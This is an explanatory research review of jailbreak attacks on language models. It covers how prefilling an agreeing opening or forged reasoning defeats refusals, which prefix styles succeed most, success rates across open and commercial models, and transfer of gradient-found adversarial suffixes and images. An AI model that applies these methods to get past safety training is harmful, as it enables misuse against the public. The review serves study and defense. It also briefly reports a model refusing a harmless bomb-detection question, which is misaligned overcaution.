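The most detailed study of the mechanism is *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* by Kwon (2026), an independent researcher. Kwon prefilled a short phrase of agreement in four open-weight chat models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, then counted refusals by searching the replies for stock phrases. On the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 3%. The other three models refused between 0% and 5% of them.

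One possible explanation was that these models had failed to recognise the requests as harmful. To check, Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates whether a request is harmful from the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt. The probe separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly. Harmful requests that the models complied with scored 0.91 to 0.98 on average, about as high as the requests they had refused without the prefill.

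The prefill could not have changed those scores because it comes after the prompt. A model's computation at one token never uses later tokens, so its state at the end of the prompt is the same with or without the attack. The probe does show that these small models represented the harm strongly before the prefill. But it worked best on requests phrased like its training examples, and its scores for unsafe requests from another collection averaged only 0.49.

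A probe also can't show that the model uses the information, so Kwon altered the model's internal state while it was replying under the attack and compared each change with a control. Without any change, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused at most 7% of the time. The main results for this model are below.

| Change during the reply | Refusals | Control | Refusals with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the state at the start of the reply with the average state for harmful requests | 100% | Use the average for harmless requests | 100% |
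| Add the "harm direction" | 48% | Add a random direction of equal size | 14% |
| Add the "refusing state" to the first half | 74% | Add a random change of equal size | 0% |
| Cut early attention to the prefix | 24% | Cut as much attention to other tokens | 1% |

In the control for the first result, a state taken from harmless requests also restored every refusal. The replacement had therefore only broken the continuation, and Kwon drew no conclusion about harm from the result.

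The harm direction is the pattern in the model's internal state that the probe uses to distinguish harmful from harmless. Adding it throughout the reply restored many more refusals than random changes of the same size, so the representation of harm influences refusal. In a separate comparison, adding the direction over the first half of an 18-token reply, prefix included, raised refusals to 42%, the same rate as adding it everywhere. Refusals reached only 6% when it was added over the second half, even at double strength, and 9% when it was added only at the onset, a single token. The vulnerable part of the reply is therefore short, but longer than one token.

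To get the refusing state, Kwon recorded the average internal state early in ordinary refusals and subtracted the corresponding average for attacked replies. Adding this difference back worked on requests not used to calculate it. It had little effect on replies to harmless requests, raising their refusal rate from 12% to 18%.

The last intervention tested how the prefix continues to affect the reply. Each attention head puts a weight on every earlier token. During the first half of the reply, Kwon set the weights on the prefix to zero and increased the remaining weights to compensate. Removing weight from any tokens might disturb a model, so the control removed the same total weight from tokens in the prompt.

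Cutting attention to the prefix raised refusals from 3% to 24%. The refusal rate was 21 percentage points higher than in the control run used for the comparison, with a 95% confidence interval of 12 to 30 points. (The 1% in the table averages three control runs.) The same cut later in the reply had almost no effect, and on harmless requests it raised refusals only from 0% to 4%. On Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, refusals rose from 1% to 25%, while the control stayed at 1%.

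Most replies still contained no refusal after the cut. The cut also came too late to affect the first generated token, which the model computes at the last token of the prefix. The experiment therefore shows that attention helps sustain compliance, but not how compliance begins.

Kwon's most informative control was a base model, which had no trained refusal to recover. In the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, cutting early attention to the prefix reduced harmful content from 64% of replies to 25%, while the matched control left it at 64%. The prefix therefore helped produce harmful answers even in a model with no safety training to suppress. Kwon concludes that the attack works mainly through ordinary continuation, and that a chat model falls back on refusal when the continuation fails. Safety training still had a small effect. When the cut made compliance less likely, 24% of the lost probability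 went to refusing words in the chat model, compared with 3% in the base model.

This differs in emphasis from the competition that Deng and colleagues describe, but both can be right. Kwon found that no single attention head was necessary for refusing a plain harmful request. Deng's team switched heads off after an agreeing opening, when the model was already close to both refusing and complying, and a small change could decide which it did. Kwon saw something similar with a weaker, non-committal prefill, after which the model refused 41 requests and complied with 29. The probe's harm score then predicted somewhat better than chance which requests the model would refuse.

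### Does the model "want to be consistent"?

When a reply opens by agreeing to help, the rest usually fits that opening. A popular explanation is that the model keeps helping in order to be consistent. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) attributes such attacks partly to a "tendency for self-consistency", and Kien Do of the security company Trend Micro uses almost the same words. Self-consistency is a fair description of the text, but evidence from small models is against the idea that the model treats the opening as its own commitment and wants to honour it, and evidence from large models is mixed.

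The main objection to explaining this by a motive to keep commitments is that base models, which have had no assistant training, also continue refusals as refusals and harmful answers as harmful answers. In Kwon's experiment, models depended on the prefix in the same way with and without chat training, so a motive learned in that training can't be the main cause.

Small models may not distinguish their own words from anyone else's. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) gave chat models their own text and text from other models, and measured the entropy of their predictions, meaning how widely they spread probability over possible next tokens. Large chat models were more certain when continuing their own text. The difference in entropy was essentially absent in models of about 2 billion parameters, grew with size, and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats (units of entropy based on natural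 logarithms) at about 70 billion. A base model of that size did not show it. Prefilling works extremely well on models of 1.5 to 2 billion parameters, so it doesn't seem to depend on this kind of self-recognition.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model, internally processed a prompt that disguised a dangerous word. The model spelled out the word, began to give instructions, and refused only in the next sentence. Once it was listing ingredients, it was very likely to continue to the end of the clause or sentence, which the paper links to both English grammar and self-consistency. This constraint largely lifted at a full stop, where internal features linked to harmful requests combined with features linked to new sentences to promote a refusal. A general tendency to stay consistent with having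 agreed to help would presumably have lasted longer. Because the model wrote its own opening, the case is only indirect evidence about prefills.

The same pressure can also push a model that has started refusing to continue the refusal. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes the same model refusing a harmless question about how to detect a bomb, with the word "bomb" spelled out in separate letters. After starting to refuse, the model said it would not give advice about *creating* explosives, which nobody had asked for. When the researchers suppressed the features linked to refusing, the model completed the sentence with bomb detection instead. They present this work as preliminary, but it fits the finding that base models give safe replies after a refusing prefix.

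The best evidence from a recent large model concerns harmless preferences. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between pairs such as independent and big-budget video games, and kept the questions that a model always answered the same way. They then inserted text arguing for the other choice. When this text imitated the model's private reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 abandoned the inserted position and returned to its usual choice 48.6% of the time.

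Claude Opus 4.5 could also sometimes tell that the text was not its own. When asked afterwards, it identified between 9% and 35% of the opposing insertions, depending on their type, and never flagged a reply that it had written itself. But detection and resistance often did not occur together. When the researchers wrote the first 25 or so words of the answer itself, which is closest to an ordinary prefill, the model flagged the text but still followed it in 28% of cases. This should have been rare if the model had followed the opening only because it mistook the words for its own. However, the model was asked after it had replied, so it may not have made the distinction while it was writing.

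### From small models to large ones

The attack also works on larger models, as the 2024 results on Claude showed. In Kwon's tests of two larger open-weight models, refusals fell from 98% to 24% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 15% on the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium. Both kept more of their refusals than the models under 4 billion parameters did, but two models are too few to establish a trend, especially as they also differ in their training.

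The mechanism is less certain. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, cutting early attention to the prefix again reduced harmful content, from 68% to 30%, compared with 66% in the control. In the chat version, the cut eliminated what little harmful content there was, but refusals did not rise (20% with the cut, 24% without). The 21-point recovery therefore can't be assumed to hold even for a model about five times larger from the same family. The more general finding, that early attention to the prefix sustains the harmful answer, has held up to 7 billion parameters, the largest size Kwon tested.

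Large chat models respond differently to their own words and to inserted ones, and at least one of them often abandons an opening that contradicts its preferences. Ordinary continuation may therefore matter less in the largest models than one would expect, given that they also begin as predictors of text. The same ability might help a model recover from a harmful prefill, but Wang and colleagues' figures don't measure how often it does. They deliberately avoided harmful requests because a model might have refused those in reaction to the content rather than the tampering.

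## How often do prefilling attacks succeed on recent models?

In 2026 tests, prefilling attacks worked on most harmful requests to most of the models that accepted a prefill. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic, was the clearest exception and almost never complied. Reported success rates range from 0% to nearly 100%, partly because the models differ and partly because the studies counted success differently. The newest model tested came out in April 2026, so we can infer little from these results about the strongest models of late 2026.

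### What the studies tested

In the largest study, *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 open-weight models with 179 requests from ClearHarm, a collection that focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared 23 kinds of prefix, including plain agreement, the start of a set of instructions, an invented scholarly citation and an imitation of an internal system notice. Each kind had five versions per request, making 115 attempts at each request. A language model whose safeguards had been removed wrote most of these versions.

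Two other language models judged the replies without seeing the prefixes. A reply counted as a success only if GPT-OSS-Safeguard rated its helpfulness to the attacker at 4 or more out of 5 and Qwen3Guard labeled it harmful. Struppek and colleagues calculated two success rates. The best-strategy rate is the share of requests for which at least one of the five versions of the most successful kind of prefix worked. The any-strategy rate is the share for which at least one of the 115 tries worked.

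*Sockpuppetting* tested three open-weight chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the first 100 requests in AdvBench, which pairs each request with an agreeing opening. The researchers tried this opening in three slightly different layouts, took one reply for each, and counted the attack as successful if any of the three replies complied. They used Google's Gemma 3 27B to judge compliance.

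Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026), in *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*, tested three commercial models that can reason before they answer. They also used 100 AdvBench requests, but took only one reply per request in each condition. Depending on the condition, they prefilled forged reasoning, the opening of the answer, or both. DeepSeek V4 Flash judged the newly generated text, including its own replies. One researcher rescored 100 replies by hand and agreed with the judge on 92.

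The table gives the main results. For Struppek and colleagues, it shows the best-strategy rate first and the any-strategy rate in brackets. Brůna and colleagues opened the answer with a generic sentence of agreement.

| Study | Model | What the attacker wrote | Tries | No prefill | With prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struppek and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 671B | Start of reasoning | 5 (115) | 54% (83%) | 96% (99%) |
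| Struppek and colleagues | Qwen3-Next Instruct | Start of answer | 5 (115) | 6% (7%) | 87% (97%) |
| Struppek and colleagues | Qwen3-Next Thinking | Start of reasoning | 5 (115) | 1% (1%) | 32% (75%) |
| Struppek and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B | Start of reasoning | 5 (115) | 1% (1%) | 17% (25%) |
| Struppek and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B | Start of answer, reasoning skipped | 5 (115) | 1% (1%) | 92% (at least 99%) |
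| *Sockpuppetting* | Gemma-7B | Start of reply | 3 | under 7% | 22% |
| *Sockpuppetting* | Llama-3.1-8B | Start of reply | 3 | under 7% | 90% |
| *Sockpuppetting* | Qwen3-8B | Start of reply | 3 | under 7% | 99% |
| Brůna and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Reasoning only | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Brůna and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Answer opening only | 1 | 1% | 78% |
| Brůna and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Both | 1 | 1% | 99% |
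| Brůna and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Reasoning only | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Brůna and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Answer opening only | 1 | 0% | 19% |
| Brůna and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Both | 1 | 0% | 65% |
| Brůna and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Any of these | 1 | 0% | 0–1% |

How often a model refuses plain requests does not reliably predict how it responds to a prefill. Of the three models in *Sockpuppetting*, Qwen3-8B seemed the least likely to comply with a plain request but was the most vulnerable once the attacker wrote the opening. The same is true of Kimi-K2-Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It had one of the highest refusal rates without a prefill among the large models that Struppek and colleagues compared, yet the best strategy succeeded on more than 90% of requests.

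In most of the families that Struppek and colleagues tested at several sizes, larger models had about the same any-strategy rate as smaller ones. In one family of reasoning models, Qwen3-2507 Thinking, the rate rose from 70% at 4 billion parameters to 78% at 30 billion and 84% at 235 billion. These results are evidence against a general trend of larger models being safer, although Kwon's two larger models kept more of their refusals than the small ones did.

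Claude Haiku 4.5 does seem more resistant to prefilling than the Claude models of 2024. In the closest comparison, a single try with the prefix alone succeeded on 16% to 72% of AdvBench requests to those older models. The judge and the wording of the prefix were different, but these differences are unlikely to explain a fall to 1%. Still, one success in a hundred is compatible with a true rate of about 5%, and this study did not give the model a second try or tune a prefix to it. When the attacker supplied both forged reasoning and a generic opening, the model also began to comply and then broke off in 8% of replies.

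### Which openings work

A prefix that only agrees to help is a fairly weak attack. In tests by Struppek and colleagues on six large open-weight models, a generic offer to help had an average success rate of 19.6%, even with five versions to choose from. When the offer named the subject of the request, the average rose to 47.1%. The three most successful kinds of prefix were the imitation system notice (73.7%), the invented citation (67.5%) and the opening of a set of instructions (67.3%). Prefixes that broke up the text, such as by reversing the letters of each word, did badly.

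Brůna and colleagues also found that replacing the generic opening with one written for the request, which names its subject, raised the success rate from 19% to 56% on DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 78% to 83% on Gemini 3 Flash Preview. A plausible reason is that a model can easily follow a generic offer to help with a refusal or a harmless alternative, but has fewer natural ways to continue once the opening names the dangerous subject.

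No single prefix was best for every model. In *Sockpuppetting*, a trivial change of layout raised the success rate on Qwen3-8B from 61% to 98%, but made little difference on Llama or Gemma. On the full set of 520 AdvBench requests, the best single layout succeeded 77.1% of the time on Llama and 23.1% on Gemma, and trying all three layouts raised those rates to 87.7% and 26.9%. The researchers suggest that models may reject openings that are too unlike their usual style. Even for innocent requests, none of the three models naturally began its replies with the stock word of agreement used in most such attacks.

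Tests of prefixes written for a specific model fit this idea. Struppek and colleagues studied how Qwen3-Next Thinking normally reasoned about borderline requests and wrote a prefix that imitated it. The success rate rose from 32.4% for the best general strategy to 54.8%, and to 83.8% when they also cut the reasoning short after the prefix. They did little tuning, so the 32% in the table is better read as the success rate of an attacker who hasn't studied the model than as the limit of what prefilling can achieve.

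An attacker can also use a second language model to tune the prefill. *Sockpuppetting* cites earlier work in which adaptive prefill attacks succeeded on more than 99% of requests to several leading models, some of them closed.

Gradient-based search took longer than prefilling and succeeded less often. In *Sockpuppetting*, searching for a separate suffix for each request took about 64 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, for 100 requests to each of the three models. On Llama and Gemma, the suffixes worked about as often as using no attack. The whole prefill experiment, including judging, took about seven hours, and its success rate was up to 82 percentage points higher than the search's. The researchers warn that their version of the search did worse than most published ones, so the gap probably overstates prefilling's advantage.

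The paper also combined the two methods in a hybrid it calls sockpuppetting, which uses gradients to find a string that goes at the start of the model's reply. The stronger version, which built a single string one token at a time to use for all requests, succeeded 31% of the time on Gemma, compared with 22% for the three simple layouts. On Llama and Qwen, the simple layouts succeeded more often and took a small fraction of the computation. The hybrid beat a search confined to the user's message by up to 64 percentage points, but the two searches aimed for slightly different phrases of agreement, and a follow-up experiment suggested that part of the gain came from this difference.

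Gemma resisted best, partly because it often refused even after an attack got it to produce something close to the agreeing opening. Sometimes the refusal was so abrupt that it didn't fit the text before it. Qwen seemed to refuse after such an opening least often. The researchers base these observations on reading replies, not on a count.

### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning could help a model notice that a request is harmful before it answers, but it also gives an attacker who can write part of the reasoning another place to interfere.

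Brůna and colleagues separated the two effects by crossing forged reasoning with different answer openings. For each request, a model without safeguards wrote a first-person, step-by-step plan for carrying it out, and they added a closing sentence to discourage the target from reasoning further. With this plan but no answer opening, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with none of the 100 requests, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview complied with one, the same as with no attack.

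The same plan made a large difference when the attacker also wrote the start of the answer. With the generic opening, adding the plan raised the success rate from 19% to 65% on DeepSeek and from 78% to 99% on Gemini. With openings written for each request, it raised the rate from 56% to 76% on DeepSeek and from 83% to 97% on Gemini. Forged reasoning therefore seems to make a model more likely to continue an answer that has already begun, but doesn't seem to be enough to make it start one.

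They explain this by where the forged text stops. The plan ended with a complete sentence, so many continuations were natural, including a refusal. The answer opening stopped partway through a sentence, so the most likely continuation was the promised content. Anthropic's researchers saw something similar inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, which returned to refusing only when it reached the end of a sentence. However, Brůna and colleagues did not measure the token probabilities, and the two kinds of text differed in more than their endings.

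Ending with a complete sentence can't be the whole explanation, because some of the prefixes Struppek and colleagues found most effective, including the imitation system notice, could also end that way. Another possibility is that forged reasoning lets the model write the first words of the answer, which refusal training affects most. An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by ending the answer opening with a full stop or leaving the forged reasoning unfinished.

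The result for forged reasoning alone is also limited, because only DeepSeek's API had a field for the model's reasoning. For Gemini and Claude, the researchers put the plan inside the answer, between markers like those some models use to enclose their reasoning. Gemini was therefore continuing an ordinary prefill that looked like reasoning. It complied after 1% of these long, explicitly harmful plans and 78% of the short sentences of agreement, so how a prefill leads into the answer can matter much more than how much harmful intent it contains.

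Struppek and colleagues wrote only the start of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, let the model continue from there, and succeeded on 96% of requests with their best strategy. The harmful content appeared almost entirely in the reasoning, and the answer that followed was often a refusal. They counted these cases as successes because the reasoning already contained organised instructions or working code. Brůna and colleagues supplied a finished plan and judged what came after it, so the two sets of results do not necessarily conflict.

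Which way of counting makes sense depends on how much of the output the attacker can read. Someone running an open-weight model can read everything it generates, so the attack succeeds even if the model refuses after giving detailed instructions. If an API encrypts the reasoning or returns only a summary, the caller may see only the refusal, and the same attack would have failed.

Reasoning can leak harmful content even without a prefill. Across 115 plain requests of each kind, DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful reply to 83% of the ClearHarm requests when it reasoned, but to 14% when Struppek and colleagues made it skip the reasoning. Much of the difference presumably comes from what the model wrote in its reasoning.

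The best evidence that reasoning can protect a model comes from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Struppek and colleagues tried 115 prefixes in its reasoning, and at least one worked for only 25% of requests. The model usually explained briefly why the request was not allowed and then refused. When they left the reasoning empty and prefilled the answer instead, the rate rose to at least 99%. Brůna and colleagues take the gap between DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash Preview as partial support for the idea that a visible reasoning stage helps, but that gap is less informative than a comparison within one model, because the two models also differ in training and in much else.

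Reasoning does not protect every model. Skipping it raised the best-strategy success rate on Qwen3-14B from 55% to 89%, but lowered it on DeepSeek-R1 from 96% to 67%. Newer Qwen models largely reasoned despite the attempt to skip it. GPT-OSS can also be attacked successfully when it reasons. Struppek and colleagues wrote a prefix that imitated its usual safety check but ended with the wrong verdict, and the attack succeeded on 92.2% of requests.

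### Why the rates can't be ranked

The table doesn't show whether Qwen3-8B, at 99%, is more vulnerable than DeepSeek V4 Flash, at 65%, because Qwen had three chances at each request and DeepSeek had one, and different models judged their replies.

The number of tries can greatly change the measured success rate, even when the model, replies and judges are the same. Qwen3-Base 14B, which has had no chat training, was sent each plain request 115 times, as the other models were. When the replies were split into 23 groups of five, the best group had a success rate of 34%. When a request counted as a success if any of its 115 replies was harmful, the rate was 92%.

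The best-strategy rate also depends on information an attacker might not have, because the researchers tried all 23 strategies on a model and then picked the one that had done best. Someone attacking an unfamiliar model would have to guess which strategy to use, or use more tries to find out. The any-strategy rate doesn't depend on knowing the best strategy in advance, but the attacker has to recognise a good reply among as many as 115.

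The choice of judge makes an even larger difference. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, the best-strategy rate was 87.7% with GPT-OSS-Safeguard as the judge, 97.2% with Qwen3Guard, and 32.4% when both had to count the same reply as a success. The last figure can be so much lower because the best strategy may differ between judges, and they may accept different replies to the same request. A study using either judge alone would have described this model as highly vulnerable, but Struppek and colleagues single it out as one of the more robust.

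Judges can disagree even when nobody is attacking the model. In the best group of five plain requests to Qwen3-Next Instruct, Qwen3Guard found a harmful reply to 69.8% of requests, while GPT-OSS-Safeguard found one to 7.8%. With Qwen3Guard alone, the best prefill strategy appears to raise the rate from 70% to 99%, but with both judges the increase was from 6% to 87%. The choice of judge therefore changes both the final rate and how much the attack appears to raise it.

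Requiring agreement gives a sensibly cautious estimate, but neither of the other studies did it. *Sockpuppetting* first tried Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, which tended to record a refusal when a model warned about the dangers and then helped anyway. The researchers replaced it with Gemma 3 and checked some of its decisions by hand, without measuring its error rate. Brůna and colleagues did measure agreement with a person, but only for one model and one condition.

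Success rates also depend on the requests tested, and changing them can raise the rate for one model while lowering it for another. Struppek and colleagues repeated their tests on StrongREJECT, a broader collection of 313 requests that includes disinformation, fraud and violence. The best-strategy rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 96% on ClearHarm and 67% on StrongREJECT. For Qwen3-Next Thinking it was 32% on ClearHarm and 42% on StrongREJECT. The gap between the two models was therefore 64 points on ClearHarm but 25 on StrongREJECT, so the difference between two models under the same attack depends partly on the requests.

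AdvBench, which the other two studies used, dates from 2023. Developers have had years to train models on its requests and the agreeing openings that come with them, so a low success rate could partly reflect such training. Many of its requests are also broad enough for a judge to accept a fairly general answer, which raises the rate. Both effects vary between models.

Published success rates can vary widely even for the same attack on the same model. *Sockpuppetting* lists five for the same gradient search against Llama-2-7B on AdvBench: 88%, 68%, 43%, 33% and 23.7%. That spread is larger than many of the differences in the table. Results for prefilling on commercial APIs also vary. The highest rate Do found among the models he tested was 15.7%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, far below the 78% for its successor with a generic opening.

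### Whether the answers are any use

A judge can count a reply as harmful without checking whether it would help anyone. In *Sockpuppetting*, Qwen responded to one suffix found using gradients by saying it would give an encrypted recipe for an explosive, but the "encrypted" text was only a repeating string. Struppek and colleagues used a stricter test that scored helpfulness, but they did not check whether the instructions were correct because that would have required specialist knowledge of dangerous subjects. They expect most of the instructions to be largely correct, since the same models are usually accurate on harmless questions.

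They tested part of that assumption by prefilling answers to mathematics problems. GPT-OSS-120B normally solved 96.2% of them. With the reasoning skipped, almost every kind of prefix lowered its score, by 10 to 54 percentage points. The invented citation, one of the most successful attacks, worked on nearly every request but lowered the mathematics score by 37.7 points. The average loss on graduate-level science questions was smaller, at 14.8 points.

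The prefix that imitated the model's own safety check avoided most of this loss, lowering scores by only 4.8 points in mathematics and 4.1 in science. Its harmful replies were also longer, averaging 2,912 tokens compared with 1,754 for the general strategies. The two Qwen3-Next models, which were tested with their reasoning intact, lost little or nothing in mathematics under most prefixes. The damage to a model's abilities therefore seems to come mainly from removing the reasoning stage rather than from prefilling itself.

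Struppek and colleagues argue that the loss may not matter because many harmful requests call for facts rather than complex reasoning. That is probably true of the requests they used, which mostly ask for general information. The argument is less convincing for requests to solve a specific technical problem, which they did not test.

Prefilling an open-weight model also has to be compared with using a version whose weights someone has altered to remove refusals, which an attacker can often download. With five tries and no prefill, altered versions of GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-Next Instruct and Qwen3-Next Thinking succeeded on 98.3%, 91.6% and 78.2% of the ClearHarm requests. When GPT-5.2 compared the best replies for clarity, completeness and depth, it picked the prefilled model's reply in 86.9% of cases for GPT-OSS, but the altered version's in 85.8% and 92.2% for the two Qwen models.

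## When does an attack found on one model work on another?

Attacks transfer most reliably between closely related models, or to a target that is already easy to jailbreak. In 2026 tests, meaningless strings found by automated search almost never worked on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. A selected set of readable prompts found on an open-weight model worked 70% of the time on GPT-5, but much less often on recent Claude models. Researchers have several explanations for these differences and have tested them mostly on open-weight models.

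### One suffix for many requests and models

An adversarial suffix can transfer to requests that were not used to find it, which researchers call universality, or to models that were not used to find it. Someone who wants to misuse a closed model for many purposes needs a suffix that does both, but a suffix may do only one.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, tried to get both at once. They introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the gradient-based search described earlier. For a request x and a suffix s, the search tries to make an agreeing opening t as likely as possible, which means making this loss small:

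L(x, s) = −log p(t | x, s)

The opening t repeats the request because a search that aimed only for an agreeing first word might find a suffix instructing the model to ignore the request and tell a joke, which the model would agree to do.

To find a suffix that works widely, the search adds up the losses over several requests i and several surrogate models m:

total loss = Σₘ Σᵢ −log pₘ(tᵢ | xᵢ, s)

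The sum penalises a suffix that works on only one model. With two surrogates and one request, a suffix that gives the opening a probability of 90% on one model and 0.01% on the other has a total loss of about 9.3. A suffix that gives it 30% on both has a total loss of about 2.4, so the search selects that one. Zou and colleagues got better results by starting with one request and adding another each time the suffix worked on all the requests so far.

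Suffixes optimised on 25 requests worked on 98% of 100 new requests on Vicuna-7B, an open-weight chat model, and on 84% on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

For the closed models, Zou and colleagues made two suffixes using two sizes of Vicuna and a third using Vicuna and Guanaco, another open-weight chat model. They tried them on 388 new requests:

| What they sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
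|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Any of these four attacks | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

These results are now mainly of historical interest, but they showed that someone could attack a closed model with a string found entirely on small open ones. In the last row, each request got up to four tries. Google's PaLM 2 got more, because an attack on it counted as successful if any of eight replies to a prompt complied.

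The best choice of surrogates depended on the target model. The suffix made with Guanaco did far better on Claude 1 than the Vicuna suffixes, but slightly worse on GPT-4. Claude 2 resisted all of these attacks, and Zou and colleagues suspected that a content filter in its chat interface was partly responsible. Andriushchenko and colleagues later used a hand-written prompt that usually worked on Claude 2, so the model was not robust in general.

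### Where transfer failed

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested the same method on 13 open-weight models and found that its attacks transferred poorly and inconsistently. They made three suffixes with each of three sets of surrogates from the 2023 study, and measured how much each suffix raised the attack success rate. Some suffixes worked on models such as Koala-7B and MPT-7B-Chat. But the average increase was close to zero on the six models whose safety training used preference optimisation, which teaches a model from comparisons between better and worse replies.

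The 2024 paper first titled *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* used "universal" to mean working on every model. Many of its suffixes did work across different requests. On models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example replies, suffixes optimised on 25 requests also worked on new requests about hate speech and controversial topics.

Meade and colleagues searched for about 1,730 steps on average, compared with 500 in the original study, and a longer search may make a suffix transfer less well. But the longer search can't explain the whole disagreement. When they repeated part of the original experiment with 500 steps and the original judge, they got similar results on the models both studies tested, and still saw no transfer to Llama-2-7B-Chat. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but found little transfer to GPT-4. The two studies therefore differ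 mainly in the targets they chose.

Suffixes optimised on the preference-trained models did not transfer either, even between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-Chat. This is weaker evidence against transfer than it seems, because many of those suffixes barely worked on the model they were optimised on. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, they raised the success rate by only 4 percentage points on average.

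Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, got an even more negative result with images. They studied more than 40 open-weight models that accept both images and text, and optimised images to make a model answer harmful requests. Every image worked across many requests on the model it was made for, but hardly any worked on another model, even when the two models shared a language model or the component that processes images.

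An image optimised against eight models at once jailbroke all eight, in about as many steps as it took to jailbreak one, but failed on every model outside the group. So a low value of the summed loss above, even across several surrogates, does not show that the attack relies on something other models share.

Schaeffer and colleagues found transfer only between nearly identical models. They optimised an image on one of four models that had the same starting point and partly shared training data. Claude 3 Opus rated how harmful and helpful the replies were. The other three models' scores rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the attacked model. Further training of the same model weakened the attack, and training in two stages instead of one defeated it. An image optimised on eight models closely related to the target worked almost as well as one optimised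 on the target itself, except when the target was the model trained in two stages.

Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that transferable image jailbreaks do not exist, and later work has reported progress. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes the earlier failures to a training loss that made images overfit the surrogate. Its attack restricts how the image can change and targets the reply's meaning instead of its exact wording. This attack transferred much better.

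*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) offers a different explanation, based on where an attack enters the model. In its experiments on image classifiers, pixel changes that attacked one classifier could transfer to others. Similar changes made directly to a classifier's internal state harmed it but showed little or no transfer. An image jailbreak may behave more like the second kind of attack, because a vision-language model converts the image into internal vectors before passing it to the language model, whereas a text suffix enters as ordinary tokens.

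### Similar internal representations

Schaeffer and colleagues had no precise definition of "highly similar" models. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, proposed one and tested it on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

They gave each model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its internal state at the end of each prompt, about four-fifths of the way through its layers. For every prompt, they listed the 100 others whose internal states were closest to it. The similarity of two models is the share of these neighbour pairs that they have in common:

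similarity = (pairs found in both models) / (pairs found in either model)

If two models share 60 of the 100 neighbours for every prompt, the similarity is 60/140, or about 0.43. Identical models would score 1. The measure uses only harmless prompts, so it doesn't depend on whether the models refuse the same requests.

Angell and colleagues then tested 33 jailbreak strategies on 313 harmful requests, collecting ten replies to each of the resulting 10,329 prompts. They defined a prompt's strength on a model as the judge's average score over the ten replies, and its success as the highest of the ten scores. A prompt that scores 0.9 once and 0 nine times has a success of 0.9 but a strength of 0.09.

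For each pair of models, the study measured how well a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Strength was a good predictor for every highly similar pair and for some dissimilar pairs, so similarity seems sufficient but not necessary. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. However, the measure compares prompts with each other, so strength could be a good predictor even if few prompts worked on the target.

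A correlation like this could have other causes, so Angell and colleagues also tried to make models more similar. They used distillation, which trains one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). The students learned from the teachers' replies to 52,000 harmless prompts and, to preserve their safety training, from their own refusals of harmful requests.

In the largest pair, with Gemma-2 27B as the teacher and Qwen-2.5 14B as the student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which is roughly a rise from 44 shared neighbours out of 100 to 59. In all three pairs tested, jailbreaks that were strong on the student became more successful on the teacher, both for the fixed set of prompts and for suffixes optimised on the student.

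This experiment is the best evidence that similarity causes transfer, though distillation also changes a student's writing style and how it interprets instructions. Transfer did not closely track similarity as both rose, which Angell and colleagues attribute to measuring similarity at a single layer. An attacker using this method would need only harmless replies from the target, which any API provides. But all the teachers were open-weight models, so it is unknown whether the method works as well against a closed one.

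### Shared training data

Models can also resemble each other because they share training data. Zou and colleagues suggested this as a reason for their attack's high success rate on GPT-3.5, since Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's replies and was therefore partly a distilled copy of the target.

The pattern still held in *TAO-Attack* (2026), where a suffix optimised on Vicuna-7B succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but had low success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models. This fits the distillation explanation, but GPT-3.5 Turbo is also an easy target. The hand-written prompt in the 2024 study worked on it every time without any suffix.

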